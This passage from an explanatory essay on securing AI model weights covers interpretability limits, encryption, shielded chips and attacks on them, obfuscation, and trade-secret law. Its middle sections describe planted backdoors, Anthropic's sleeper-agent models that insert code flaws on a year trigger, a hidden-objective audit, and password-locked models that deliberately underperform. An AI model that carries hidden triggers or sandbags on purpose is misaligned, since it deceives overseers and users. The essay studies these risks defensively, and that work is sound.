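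Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. A commercial language model learns a vast number of tasks, so it may have fewer explanations than its size suggests.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always help, as a small example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows. A network copies its input to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A alone or B alone can explain every output, and the two explanations are equally simple. Changing one unit at a time shows that both explanations are incomplete. For example, if the input is 0 and we set B to 1, the output becomes 1, which the explanation using only A can't account for.

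Evidence of the same problem in real language models is growing. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several circuits with little overlap that all reproduce the model's behaviour. A large model contains so many sets of connections that some very different ones produce almost the same result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in three families of language models and found that alternative groups were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. It also found that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than giving them values from a different input.

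Researchers disagree about whether these alternatives are different explanations. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different parts that did the same job and could replace each other. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its circuits could not replace each other. The first paper varied the input text and the second varied the researchers' methods, so both results may be right.

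Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations may not matter if they all help us predict and control the model. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. A thief who wants to weaken a model's refusals needs only one explanation that works. But someone who wants to be sure that a behaviour is gone needs to know every way the model can produce it. In the example with units A and B, a person who believed the explanation using only A might remove A and find the output unchanged.

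### Optimists and sceptics

In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that recent advances had convinced him interpretability research was on the right track, and he set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027. He hoped for something like a brain scan for AI, perhaps within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful AI would arrive first.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in May 2025 that trying to explain AI models by working upwards from single units is misguided. They compare the models to the weather and the brain, complex systems whose behaviour doesn't reduce to a few simple mechanisms, and they doubt that anyone can condense a terabyte of weights into an explanation a person could grasp. They also note that over a decade of research has brought little practical benefit, and that Google DeepMind scaled back its work on sparse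 autoencoders that spring. They would rather study broad patterns in a model's intermediate results.

A model's size doesn't necessarily make it hard to explain. A telephone directory is too long to memorise, but one sentence can explain how it works. Much of a language model's terabyte presumably stores facts, and a useful explanation could describe how the model looks up and combines them without listing them all. It would still have to cover everything the model does besides looking things up, which could be difficult. Explaining the addition network took a great deal of work, even though that network has only one short rule.

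The record of slow progress is harder to answer. Neel Nanda, who led the work on the addition network, wrote in May 2025 that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI, though he still thought it useful alongside other safeguards. Later that year, his team at Google DeepMind shifted from trying to understand whole models to using whatever methods help with particular safety problems. In November 2026, shortly before the year Amodei had set as his target, Barez and colleagues treated the "pragmatic" and "ambitious" versions of the field as separate directions. They wrote that it was unclear whether current methods were suitable or sufficient for the dangerous failures that ordinary testing misses.

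Amodei also aims for less than a full explanation. Just as a doctor can recognise a tumour on a scan without knowing how the brain works, a developer might detect a dangerous tendency in a model that remains mostly opaque. This would be useful to the owner, but it wouldn't show that anyone can explain the model.

### Replacing part of a model with code

One way to test whether an explanation is complete is to write a program from it and put the program in place of the part it explains. If the explanation is right, the model should work as well as before. We can measure the result by how much of the part's contribution the program recovers:

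share recovered = (loss without the part − loss with the program) ÷ (loss without the part − original loss)

For example, if the original loss is 2.0, removing the part raises it to 3.0, and the program lowers it to 2.1, the share recovered is 0.9 ÷ 1.0, or 90%.

Features that reproduce a high share of a layer's results can still miss much of what makes the model good. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, then ran the model with one layer's results replaced by the features' reconstruction of them. It performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

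The program also has to be readable. Otherwise, a second neural network trained to imitate the part, or a table of every input and output, would pass the test without explaining anything. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Zhong and colleagues relied on something like a table for one step of the Pizza method. They checked what the middle layer did by running it on every possible input, but didn't explain how it did it. Testing every input is practical with 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of numbers but not with a language model.

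Nanda and colleagues came close to passing this test when they replaced 433 units with formulas, but left the other 79 in place. In the Breakout experiment from the first section, two language models wrote programs that replaced an entire network, but that network had followed a plan from the start. Nobody has published a readable program that replaces a whole commercial language model. A convincing first step would be to replace one complete layer of an open-weight model and test the replacement on both ordinary and unusual inputs.

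### What the owner has that a thief lacks

A thief's copy has the same weights as the owner's model, so it works the same way and is equally opaque to both of them. A different model may work differently, even if it was trained in the same way. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 networks that had all learned to tell perfectly whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. The smallest group of units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. So if a company publishes an explanation of its model, a thief can apply it directly to the stolen copy, but it might not apply to a version that a rival rebuilt or trained to imitate the original.

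The owner of a model has an advantage over a thief because it has the training records. Suppose a model gives the wrong dose of a children's medicine. The owner can look for the mistake in the training data, check earlier saved versions to see when it first appeared, then remove the bad examples and retrain. Barez and colleagues review methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, but these methods are of little use to someone who has only the finished weights. The thief can still correct the dose by fine-tuning, without learning what caused the error.

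The owner may also have better tools for looking inside the model, though this advantage is smaller. Anyone can download *circuit-tracer*, a program that produces attribution graphs and lets the user change features. It requires a transcoder trained for the specific model, so a thief would have to train one on the stolen copy. That takes chips and a lot of text, but the text wouldn't have to be the owner's.

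Better tools for understanding models would help both owners and thieves. The owner could find faults before releasing a model. A thief could remove the safeguards with less damage to other abilities, or search for a secret phrase that would identify the copy. With good enough tools, a thief might even recover some of the know-how that can't now be obtained by stealing the weights. Barez and colleagues include malicious use among the field's risks. A thief may gain more than the owner from such tools, because the owner can already fix many problems by changing how it trains the next version.

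### Hidden behaviour in a stolen copy

Opacity is a bigger problem for a thief who needs to trust the copy. A government that wanted to use a stolen model to write software for its ministries, for example, would need to know that the model doesn't insert security flaws when the name of a particular ministry appears. The owner could have trained this behaviour into the model as a trap, or a disloyal employee could have done so without the owner's knowledge.

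In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in a model that is impossible to detect in practice. The trainer can then use a secret key to alter any input slightly and change the model's answer.

The paper's first result covers people who can only send the model inputs and see its answers. An attacker can add a backdoor to any model so that no efficient program with this access can find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. This assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as nearly all cryptographers believe. The second result covers people who can also see the weights. For certain simple networks, which combine a set of random calculations with one trained layer, no efficient program can tell a model with a backdoor from one without. This assumes that a particular mathematical problem, related to those behind some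 modern encryption, is hard to solve.

If their assumptions hold, the two results together rule out any efficient method for finding every backdoor in every network. They don't show that a thief can't check a stolen language model. The first doesn't apply to someone with the weights, who might notice the extra machinery, and the second applies to networks much simpler than a transformer. Even an undetectable backdoor isn't necessarily permanent, because further training might happen to destroy it.

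In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The usual safety training didn't reliably remove this hidden behaviour. A few months later, the company reported that a simple detector using the models' intermediate results could nearly always detect when they were about to misbehave. The researchers warned that behaviour arising by itself might be harder to detect than behaviour they had planted.

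Another Anthropic experiment, published in March 2025, gives some idea of how much the training records help. The company trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had both the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. A thief would have the weights but not the data. Repeating the experiment with a team that had only the weights would show how much of a disadvantage this is.

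In the meantime, a thief can limit the danger without understanding the model. They can run it on isolated computers, have people check the code it writes, and keep it away from anything important. These precautions make the copy less useful for sensitive work, but they matter much less to someone who wants to use it to attack other people's systems. Companies that download open-weight models already accept a similar risk.

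## Whether encryption, shielded chips or scrambling can make a copy useless

A wary thief's precautions make a stolen copy less convenient to use, but it still runs. To stop it running, the owner has to lock it. A standard for judging such protection comes from a set of rules for military ciphers that Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught in Paris, published in 1883. He wrote that a cipher should not depend on keeping its design secret and should cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle and usually state it more broadly, as the rule that a system should stay secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except the key.

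By this standard opacity isn't a lock, because there is no key that the thief lacks. The two-input network shows the difference. Suppose its owner hides the nine weights by adding a secret number to each:

| | First middle unit | Second middle unit | Output unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, −1 | 1, −2, 0 |
| Secret numbers (the key) | 3, −2, 5 | 0, 4, −1 | 2, 6, −3 |
| Stored file | 4, −1, 5 | 1, 5, −2 | 3, 4, −3 |

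A thief who runs the stored file gets 12, 21, 24 and 37 for the four inputs instead of 0, 1, 1 and 0. Even someone who understands the original network perfectly needs the key to use this file, and anyone with the key can restore the network by subtraction without understanding it.

Real ciphers are much harder to break than this, and their keys are short. A common key size is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, which allows about 10^77 different keys, far too many to try. One such key can protect all 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3, but it is much easier to steal than the weights. The slow connection that would delay the theft of K3's files by two weeks would transmit the key in less than a thousandth of a second, and an employee could copy it onto a slip of paper. Companies therefore need to keep the key well away from the file.

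A developer could also try to build a password lock into the model's weights, where opacity would hide it. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to do badly at a task unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to bring the ability back without the password. So a thief doesn't need to know the password or find the lock in the weights to remove it.

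### Where the weights have to be readable

Encryption protects weights well on a disk. It also protects them in transit between machines, which can agree on a temporary key that no eavesdropper learns. But a chip that runs the model has to multiply the inputs by the real weights, as the wrong answers above show, so on an ordinary server the weights are readable in memory while the model runs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists who could read them there: the operating system, the software that divides the machine among customers, and anyone with physical access. A popular closed model runs on many servers day and night, and an intruder who controls one of them doesn't need to break the disk encryption.

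Cryptographers know how to calculate with encrypted numbers. Suppose the owner multiplies a weight of 2 by a secret 7 and stores it as 14. Anyone can multiply the 14 by an input of 3 to get 42, but only someone who knows the 7 can turn this into the correct result, 6. This simple scheme would be easy to break. In 2009, Craig Gentry described the first secure method for arbitrary calculations, known as fully homomorphic encryption. A thief could run a model encrypted this way but couldn't read its answers. The method is still far too slow for large language models.

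### OpenAI's encrypted checkpoints

OpenAI announced "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" in August 2026, after concluding that GPT-6 Astra might be able to attack well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company encrypted Astra's checkpoints, the versions of the weights saved during training, and tightened access to them. Checkpoints need protecting because a long training run can leave many of them in storage, and the later ones may be almost as capable as the finished model.

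OpenAI has published little about how the encryption works. *Safety overview* (2026) mentions "checkpoint encryption" but not who holds the keys or whether the weights stay encrypted while Astra answers customers. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why a model this capable needs safeguards even during development, but it covers misuse and unauthorised actions by the model, not weight encryption.

OpenAI has disclosed more about the surrounding controls. It limits what data can leave its systems and watches specifically for attempts to take weights. According to OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, an earlier post, staff need approval from more than one person to reach storage that contains weights, and the permission expires. These rules matter as much as the encryption because anyone whose job includes loading a checkpoint must be able to get it decrypted.

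If the encryption meets Kerckhoffs's standard, OpenAI could describe its design without weakening it. Keeping the details secret may slow an attacker down, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether a stolen checkpoint would be useless to a disloyal employee or only to a stranger.

### How a shielded chip works

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* argued for chips that would let weights stay encrypted until they are ready for use. Chip makers already sell a version of this, called a trusted execution environment or enclave. The processor runs a program in a protected area and encrypts that area's memory with keys the operating system never receives, so whoever operates the machine can't read the data.

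Suppose a developer rents machines in someone else's data centre and sends its weights there in encrypted form. Before it hands over the key, it needs to know that the machine is really shielded and is running the right software, so it asks for an attestation:

1. The processor calculates a hash of the software it has loaded. A hash is a short number that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the software.
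2. It signs the hash with a secret signing key whose authenticity the manufacturer vouches for.
3. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software.
4. If both are right, the server sends the key for the weights in a form that only the protected area can read.

AI models run mostly on graphics chips, so the shielding has to cover those too. NVIDIA's H100 chip produces its own signed report and encrypts data travelling to and from the main processor, as ACM Queue explains. Machines with several of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips also encrypt the links between the chips.

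A thief who takes only the encrypted file from such a system can't run it. But attestation shows which software is running, not whether that software is safe. If the approved program has a flaw that lets an intruder send the weights out, the processor will run it anyway. An employee who can approve software could approve a version that copies the weights. Customers also still get the model's answers, so rivals can train their own models on them.

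### How much shielding slows a model down

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models with shielding on and then off, using one machine with eight B200 chips. With well-configured software, shielding reduced the models' text output by about 1 to 3%. With standard software, the loss was 30 to 40%, mostly for avoidable reasons. A service that needs 100 chips without shielding would need 103 if it lost 3% of its output, but 167 if it lost 40%.

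Shielding slows communication with a chip but not the chip's calculations. Sending a chip one piece of work took 3.45 microseconds without shielding and 15.7 with it. In a synthetic test that imitated one step of text generation, the delay almost disappeared when the program sent all 181 pieces of work in one bundle.

| How the program handed over the work | Time without shielding | Time with shielding | Ratio |
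|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate pieces | 2,644 microseconds | 6,358 microseconds | 2.41 |
| One bundle | 2,500 microseconds | 2,589 microseconds | 1.04 |

Training slowed by 10 to 13% because chips training a model together exchange a lot of data, all of which has to be encrypted.

Asad and Grunseid's company, Confidential.ai, sells this kind of computing, so it has an interest in reporting low figures. However, researchers at ETH Zurich got fairly similar ones on the older H100. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports speed losses of 4 to 8%, which shrank as the chip handled more requests at once and longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites another study that also identified transfers between the main processor and the graphics chip as an important source of delay. Slowdown is therefore no longer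 a strong reason to leave weights unshielded, provided engineers adapt the software, though none of these measurements shows whether the shielding works.

### Physical attacks on shielded machines

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine can defeat the shielding with equipment costing between $50 and $1,000. Keysight (2025) describes two such attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, by university teams in the United States, Belgium and Britain. The teams observed or interfered with the traffic between a processor and its memory. Both attacks worked on an older type of memory.

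In October a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extended the approach to the memory in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that a hobbyist could carry out the attack for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the machine's operating system. The team extracted a key from a fully updated Intel processor, and anyone holding that key can sign false attestations. They also passed NVIDIA's check while running programs with no shielding, by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own.

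If the developer's key server accepts a false attestation, it will send the weights' decryption key to an unprotected machine, where the operator can read everything. If the server accepts attestations from any genuine processor, the attacker can buy one and work on it at home, without breaking into the developer's data centre.

The manufacturers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no countermeasures, because physical attacks are out of scope for its product. Intel (2025) took the same position. According to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks. It adds that none of the three companies makes the exclusion prominent, and that many customers publicly claim more protection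 than they have. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that enclaves are supposed to guard against exactly this threat of physical access.

Shielding that fails when the operator opens the case does little for a company that rents shielded machines so that it won't have to trust that operator. It does more for a developer with its own guarded data centres, because it can still stop an intruder who comes in over the network, and guards and cameras can deal with people who enter the building.

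Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update, so the researchers expect the weakness to last. Some operators have begun to check that a machine is in a trusted data centre, or to send keys only to individually listed processors. Such a list would stop the attacker who works at home, but not one who bribes a technician to tamper with a listed machine.

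In September 2026, the company OPAQUE released an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, for sending decryption keys only to approved hardware. The TEE.fail team stole a key from a chip, and Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the standard can't detect when someone has already done this.

### Models on phones and in browsers

Weights are hardest to protect on a customer's own device. Google's Chrome browser, for example, downloads a small language model called Gemini Nano to users' computers. A device that runs a model has to contain everything needed to run it, including any decryption key. The owner can open the device, change its software and take as long as they like.

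In 2021, Zhichuang Sun and colleagues published a study of 46,753 popular apps from American and Chinese app stores. Of the apps that ran machine-learning models on the phone, 41% left them unprotected. The researchers tried fairly simple methods on apps that did protect their models and extracted models from 66% of them. If those apps were typical, the total is:

41% + (59% × 66%) ≈ 80%

Most of these models did specialised jobs such as recognising faces or reading bank cards. Some developers may not have thought them worth protecting, so the 41% is weak evidence of how hard protection is. The 66% is better evidence, because those developers had tried to protect their models.

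Some phones have shielded areas, but these are generally too small and slow for a whole language model. Researchers have therefore proposed keeping a small part of the model in the shielded area and the rest on the ordinary chip with its weights scrambled. In the two-input network, for example, the owner could multiply the weights and bias of the first middle unit by 5 and those of the second by 3. The shielded area would store these factors and undo them. A thief who copied the scrambled weights and applied the output unit's weights of 1 and −2 without undoing the factors would get outputs of 0, 5, 5 and 4.

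Simple scrambling has not protected weights well. In 2025, Pengli Wang and colleagues tested several lightweight scrambling schemes on language models and recovered the hidden weights with over 98% accuracy. The scrambled weights were still recognisably similar to those of the public model from which the private one had been fine-tuned. In 2024, Mingyi Zhou and colleagues reported recovering 98.76% of the weights from models scrambled inside apps without a shielded area. This was possible because the app had to restore the correct values to run the model.

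Both teams then proposed schemes that withstood their own attacks. This is encouraging, but designers are seldom the best people to test their own schemes, and the earlier schemes had also looked sound to their designers.

Another option is to hide the key or the unscrambling method in the app's code. This has always relied on attackers running out of patience, and AI is reducing the effort they need. OpenAI's system card describes a test in which models had to work out what compiled programs do without seeing their source code. The test has 262 versions of 19 privately written programs, some of which use techniques meant to prevent such analysis. Given four attempts at each, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 68.7%. The test doesn't involve scrambled weights, but an app that hides a key in its code also relies on compiled code being hard to analyze.

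### What perfect scrambling could achieve

In computer science, obfuscation means scrambling a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it. In 2001, Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no method can perfectly obfuscate every program. With perfect obfuscation, someone holding the scrambled program could learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn by sending it inputs and reading the outputs.

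Their proof uses two small programs and two secret numbers, each too long to guess. Program A outputs the second number if its input is the first, and otherwise outputs 0. Program B takes another program as its input, runs it on the first number, and outputs 1 if the result is the second number. A customer who can only send inputs to A will almost certainly never guess the first number, so to them A looks just like a program that always outputs 0. But someone who has A's code, however scrambled, can feed it to B. B will output 1, which it wouldn't do for a program that always outputs 0, so they learn something from the scrambled code that they couldn't learn from A's answers alone. Barak and colleagues combined A and B into a single program that no method can obfuscate perfectly.

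The proof leaves open whether neural networks can be obfuscated, because its example was constructed specifically for the proof. Weaker forms of obfuscation are also possible. One guarantees only that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build it from assumptions that most cryptographers find plausible, but their method is much too slow for large models.

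Even perfect obfuscation would leave the thief with a working model, which they could use as a customer would, but without paying or being monitored. It would remove the other advantages of having a copy, such as being able to fine-tune it, which ordinary opacity doesn't prevent.

Obfuscation could stop a thief from using a copied model only if the program also required a password and nobody could remove the check. Security would then depend on a key the thief lacks, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires.

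### Testing whether a lock holds

Some measures keep a thief from using the model at all, and others only make it more expensive.

| Measure | Can a thief use the model with only the file? | What would defeat the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Yes | Nothing needed |
| Encrypted storage | No | Stealing the key, or the weights from a running machine |
| Shielded chip | No | A flaw in the approved software, or physical tampering |
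| Password trained into the weights | Poorly at first | Fine-tuning on a few examples |
| Scrambled weights in an app | Usually, after some work | Analysis of the app as it runs |

The main doubts are about the hardware and software that hold the key. The cipher hardly needs another test, since cryptographers have attacked the standard ones for decades. A developer could test the hardware and software by training a model for the purpose and giving outside teams its encrypted weights, the full design of the system and some of the approved machines. It would pay a large reward to any team that got the model to run on an unapproved machine. The developer should let some teams open the machines and limit others to attacking over a network, because the 2025 results suggest that the outcomes will differ.

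No public test of this kind has been reported for a leading AI model. OPAQUE's public demonstration uses made-up attestations instead of real chips, according to Pogorelec, so it can't show that the hardware would resist an attack. Testers would also need more information than they have. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's shielding, calls the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. If testers had to work out the design first, a failure to break in might only mean they had run out of time.

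When a measure only makes an attack more expensive, a useful evaluation estimates what the attack would cost. If the cheapest successful attack costs $10,000 and a comparable model would cost $78 million to train, scrambling is no obstacle to a serious thief. It might still be enough to protect a small model in a phone app if a rival could train its own for less than $10,000.

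## Whether the law protects a model that nobody can explain

If a technical lock on a model fails, or the model never had one, the owner can still go to court. Trade-secret law fits best. It protects valuable information that a business keeps secret, such as a recipe or a manufacturing process, and it doesn't require the owner to understand that information.

### What counts as a trade secret

American and European law set almost the same three conditions for protecting a trade secret. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, the information must be secret and have economic value because it is secret, and the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, gives the same conditions for the EU, where the owner must have taken "reasonable steps under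 the circumstances".

The weights of a closed model appear to meet all three requirements. A defendant might dispute the second, that the company took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret, by pointing out how poorly some AI companies guard theirs. But a court is unlikely to demand RAND's highest security level, which nobody could reach in 2024. A company that sent its weights to anyone who asked would have a much weaker case.

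The conditions cover only part of a company's know-how. Under the same jury instruction, a secret an employee has memorised can still be a trade secret, but skills the employee developed at work cannot. An engineer who moves to a rival may therefore use their skill at noticing when a training run is going wrong, but not a secret training method they remember.

The owner must also show that the other party got or used the secret wrongfully. The U.S. Code (2021) lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and espionage among the "improper means", and expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation. *Acquisition, use and disclosure of trade secrets*, the second chapter of the EU's trade secrets directive, also allows independent discovery and the study, disassembly or testing of a publicly available product. So a company may work out the recipe for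 a rival's soft drink by analysing the drink, but not by bribing an employee.

### How opacity helps the owner

Under the American statute, information isn't a trade secret if others can readily work it out by proper means. Suppose the owner of the two-input network from the first section sold its answers and kept its nine numbers secret. A customer who paid for four answers could design a network that does the same job the same day, and a judge might well decide that the nine numbers weren't a trade secret.

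No published method calculates all of a closed language model's weights from its answers, so a rival cannot currently reverse-engineer them this way, although doing so would be lawful. If people understood how weights produce behaviour, a rival might be able to study the answers and work out weights that would produce them. The rival can still train a model of its own, which counts as independent derivation even if the result behaves much like the original.

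Copying a model's weights without permission is unlawful whether or not anyone can explain them. An American defendant also can't argue that they could have worked out the secret lawfully. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses*, now archived, cites a 1988 ruling that the test is whether the person needed improper means to get the secret.

According to Arcidiacono (2016), the EU's ban on unauthorised copying extends to electronic files "from which the trade secret can be deduced". A developer could therefore accuse someone who copied its weights of also taking the know-how that can be deduced from them.

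Opacity even helps companies that publish their weights. Anyone may lawfully study Kimi K3's weights for clues to how Moonshot trained the model, but the clues are so hard to interpret that Moonshot's unpublished training methods can remain trade secrets.

### A stolen copy

The law is clearest when someone breaks into a company's computers or bribes an employee and takes the weights. Under the US definition published on GovInfo, acquiring a trade secret is misappropriation if the person knows or has reason to know that someone used improper means to get it. The owner can therefore sue before the thief uses the model.

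Using the secret without consent is unlawful too. A thief who trains a new model on the stolen copy's output can avoid being caught by a comparison of the weights, but the training still uses the secret. The EU directive also covers "infringing goods", which, according to EU Monitor, include goods whose design, functioning or production "significantly benefits" from an unlawfully acquired secret. A product built around a stolen model should qualify, though a court might have to decide whether an online service counts as goods.

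The owner's main difficulty would be finding the thief and bringing them to court. A lawsuit would do little against a foreign government that uses the model in secret.

### A leaked copy that a stranger downloads

A stranger who downloads a leaked model hasn't stolen anything, so a claim against them depends on what they knew. If they had reason to know that the file came from someone with a duty to the owner to keep it secret, using it can be misappropriation. The person who leaked Mistral's Miqu model probably had such a duty, as an employee of a customer with early access. Anyone who downloaded a file labelled as a leak would find it hard to claim they didn't know it was leaked.

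The American statute also covers secrets that get out by accident. Suppose a developer puts its weights in a public folder by mistake, and a start-up downloads them, thinking the model is open-weight. The start-up has to stop using the weights if the developer writes to it the next day, but it may have a defence if the letter comes after it has spent six months building a product. By then it had made a "material change" in its position before it knew of the mistake.

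A leak can also end trade secret protection. Once thousands of people have the file, as happened with LLaMA, the owner can still pursue the person who leaked it but will struggle to persuade a court that the latest downloader took a secret. Opacity doesn't help, since a widely shared file isn't secret merely because nobody understands it. The statute sets no number of downloads or days after which a secret is lost.

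### Parameter extraction through a paid account

Someone who calculates a model's weights from answers they paid for can plausibly claim to be reverse-engineering it. When Camilla Hrdy, a law professor, asked a panel at a 2023 trade-secret conference whether anyone could reverse-engineer ChatGPT, several panellists laughed. In early 2025, she wrote for the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law that at least partial reverse-engineering was clearly possible. She asked whether judges would compare it to buying a product and taking it apart, or to flying over an unfinished factory to see inside.

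The customer's best argument is that they used only the service they bought and some mathematics. Their position is weaker than that of someone who takes apart a car they own, because the model stays on the developer's computers and the customer has usually accepted terms that forbid extraction. Hrdy notes that some courts have treated knowingly breaking such terms as improper means in itself. If other courts agree, a developer can use a contract to forbid reverse engineering that the statute otherwise allows.

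The EU directive could lead to the same dispute. It allows people to test a product that is available to the public, or one they lawfully possess if they are "free from any legally valid duty" not to acquire the secret. A developer would say its terms create such a duty. A customer could reply that the condition applies only to products in someone's possession, so anyone may test a public service.

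Hrdy cites OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical, filed in Massachusetts on 26 February 2025, as a case that could test the question. OpenEvidence gives licensed professionals unlimited use of its medical chatbot and everyone else two questions a week. It accused Pathway, a Canadian company, of using specially written prompts to extract its trade secrets and develop a competing system. The claim didn't depend on anyone having calculated the weights.

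### Distillation and the Compulife case

Distillation is harder to fit into trade-secret law, because the answers a company sells to its customers aren't secret. The most useful precedent for American developers is Compulife Software v. Newman, which Tiwari, a graduate law student, discusses in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal. The defendants hired a hacker to collect 43 million insurance quotes from Compulife's public website and used them to build a competing service.

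In 2020 the federal appeals court accepted that the database as a whole could be a trade secret, even though any visitor could see any one of the quotes. It said Compulife had implicitly allowed people to look up as many quotes as they could by hand, but that "using a bot to collect an otherwise infeasible amount of data" could be improper. In 2024 the court confirmed that the defendants' scraping was improper, and repeated that conduct can be improper without breaking any other law.

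A developer could argue that the large distillation campaigns are much the same. A person sending one request a minute, day and night, would need about 30 years to complete the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026. Anyone who collected them so quickly used programs, and the full set is more valuable than the individual answers. The false accounts strengthen the argument because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means.

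But developers offer APIs so that programs can send requests, and they charge for each one. Tiwari points out that the defendants in Compulife exceeded an implicit permission, whereas a paying API customer has express permission to query the model. The court also noted in 2024 that the defendants couldn't have scraped without copying the order of Compulife's copyrighted code, which a distiller doesn't need to do.

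It is also hard to say which secret a distiller has taken. The 43 million quotes were part of Compulife's database, but a model's answers aren't part of its weights, and the student model ends up with weights of its own. The developer would have to persuade a judge that the model's abilities are a secret, even though it sells their use to the public. This seems the most serious objection to extending Compulife, at least when the distiller uses honest accounts and ordinary answers.

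A developer has a much stronger claim over a model's hidden reasoning, which is valuable to rivals largely because the developer withholds it. Someone who manipulates the model into revealing that reasoning could still call this reverse engineering, but could hardly argue that the developer had offered the reasoning for sale.

### Contract terms and people who never accepted them

Developers' terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on a model's answers. A customer who does this is in breach of contract, and the developer doesn't need to prove that anything was secret. But a contract binds only the people who accept it. If a reseller opens an account, collects a million answers and sells them to a laboratory that never accepted the terms, only the reseller is in breach, and it may have closed down by the time the developer finds out. The "transfer stations" that Chinese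 companies use to reach American models create this problem.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, America's main anti-hacking law, has a similar gap. It forbids unauthorised access, but a customer with a valid account is authorised. According to Hrdy, the Supreme Court has indicated that breaking a contract doesn't necessarily violate the Act. A person who returns under a false name after the developer has banned them would have a weaker defence.

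Trade-secret law can reach strangers who made no promise, which is why it matters so much whether a distiller has taken a secret.

### Copyright and the database right

In the United States, copyright doesn't protect text that an AI model wrote without a human author. A federal appeals court required human authorship in Thaler v. Perlmutter in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. A distiller who copies only such text therefore doesn't infringe copyright.

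The weights have a similar problem, because a training program sets them. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* questions the argument that developers control the training closely enough to count as authors, because they often can neither predict nor interpret the result. Opacity therefore weakens a claim of authorship, even though it helps an owner claim a trade secret.

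A second objection applies even when a person chose the numbers. Copyright protects an author's expression but not how a thing works. Somebody chose the −2 in the two-input network because the network needs it to give the right answer. European judges have held that a part of a program isn't original if its technical function dictates how it looks. The code that runs a model is ordinary software, so copyright can protect it, but a thief could write different code to run the same weights.

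The EU also gives a right to people who invest heavily in making a database. It lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment can start another term. This right would be valuable after a leak because it doesn't depend on secrecy. It could cover other people's fine-tuned versions if they still contained a substantial part of the original. But only people and companies based in the EU can claim it, so it might help Mistral but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

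Wolters Kluwer's contributor thinks weights can qualify as a database, because the EU's highest court has accepted a topographical map as one. But each item in a database must have value on its own, and a single weight is uninformative by itself. The court also counts only the money an owner spent collecting existing data, not money spent creating new data. The contributor replies that the weights are in some sense already present in the training data. That is hard to accept even for the two-input network, whose four examples contain 0s and 1s but no −2.

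### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The best-known American prosecution for stealing AI secrets involved documents rather than weights. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes what he took:

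- the design and workings of Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and of its systems built from graphics chips
- the software that lets the chips communicate and carry out tasks, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer
- details of a custom network card, the SmartNIC, that Google uses in its AI supercomputers and cloud networking

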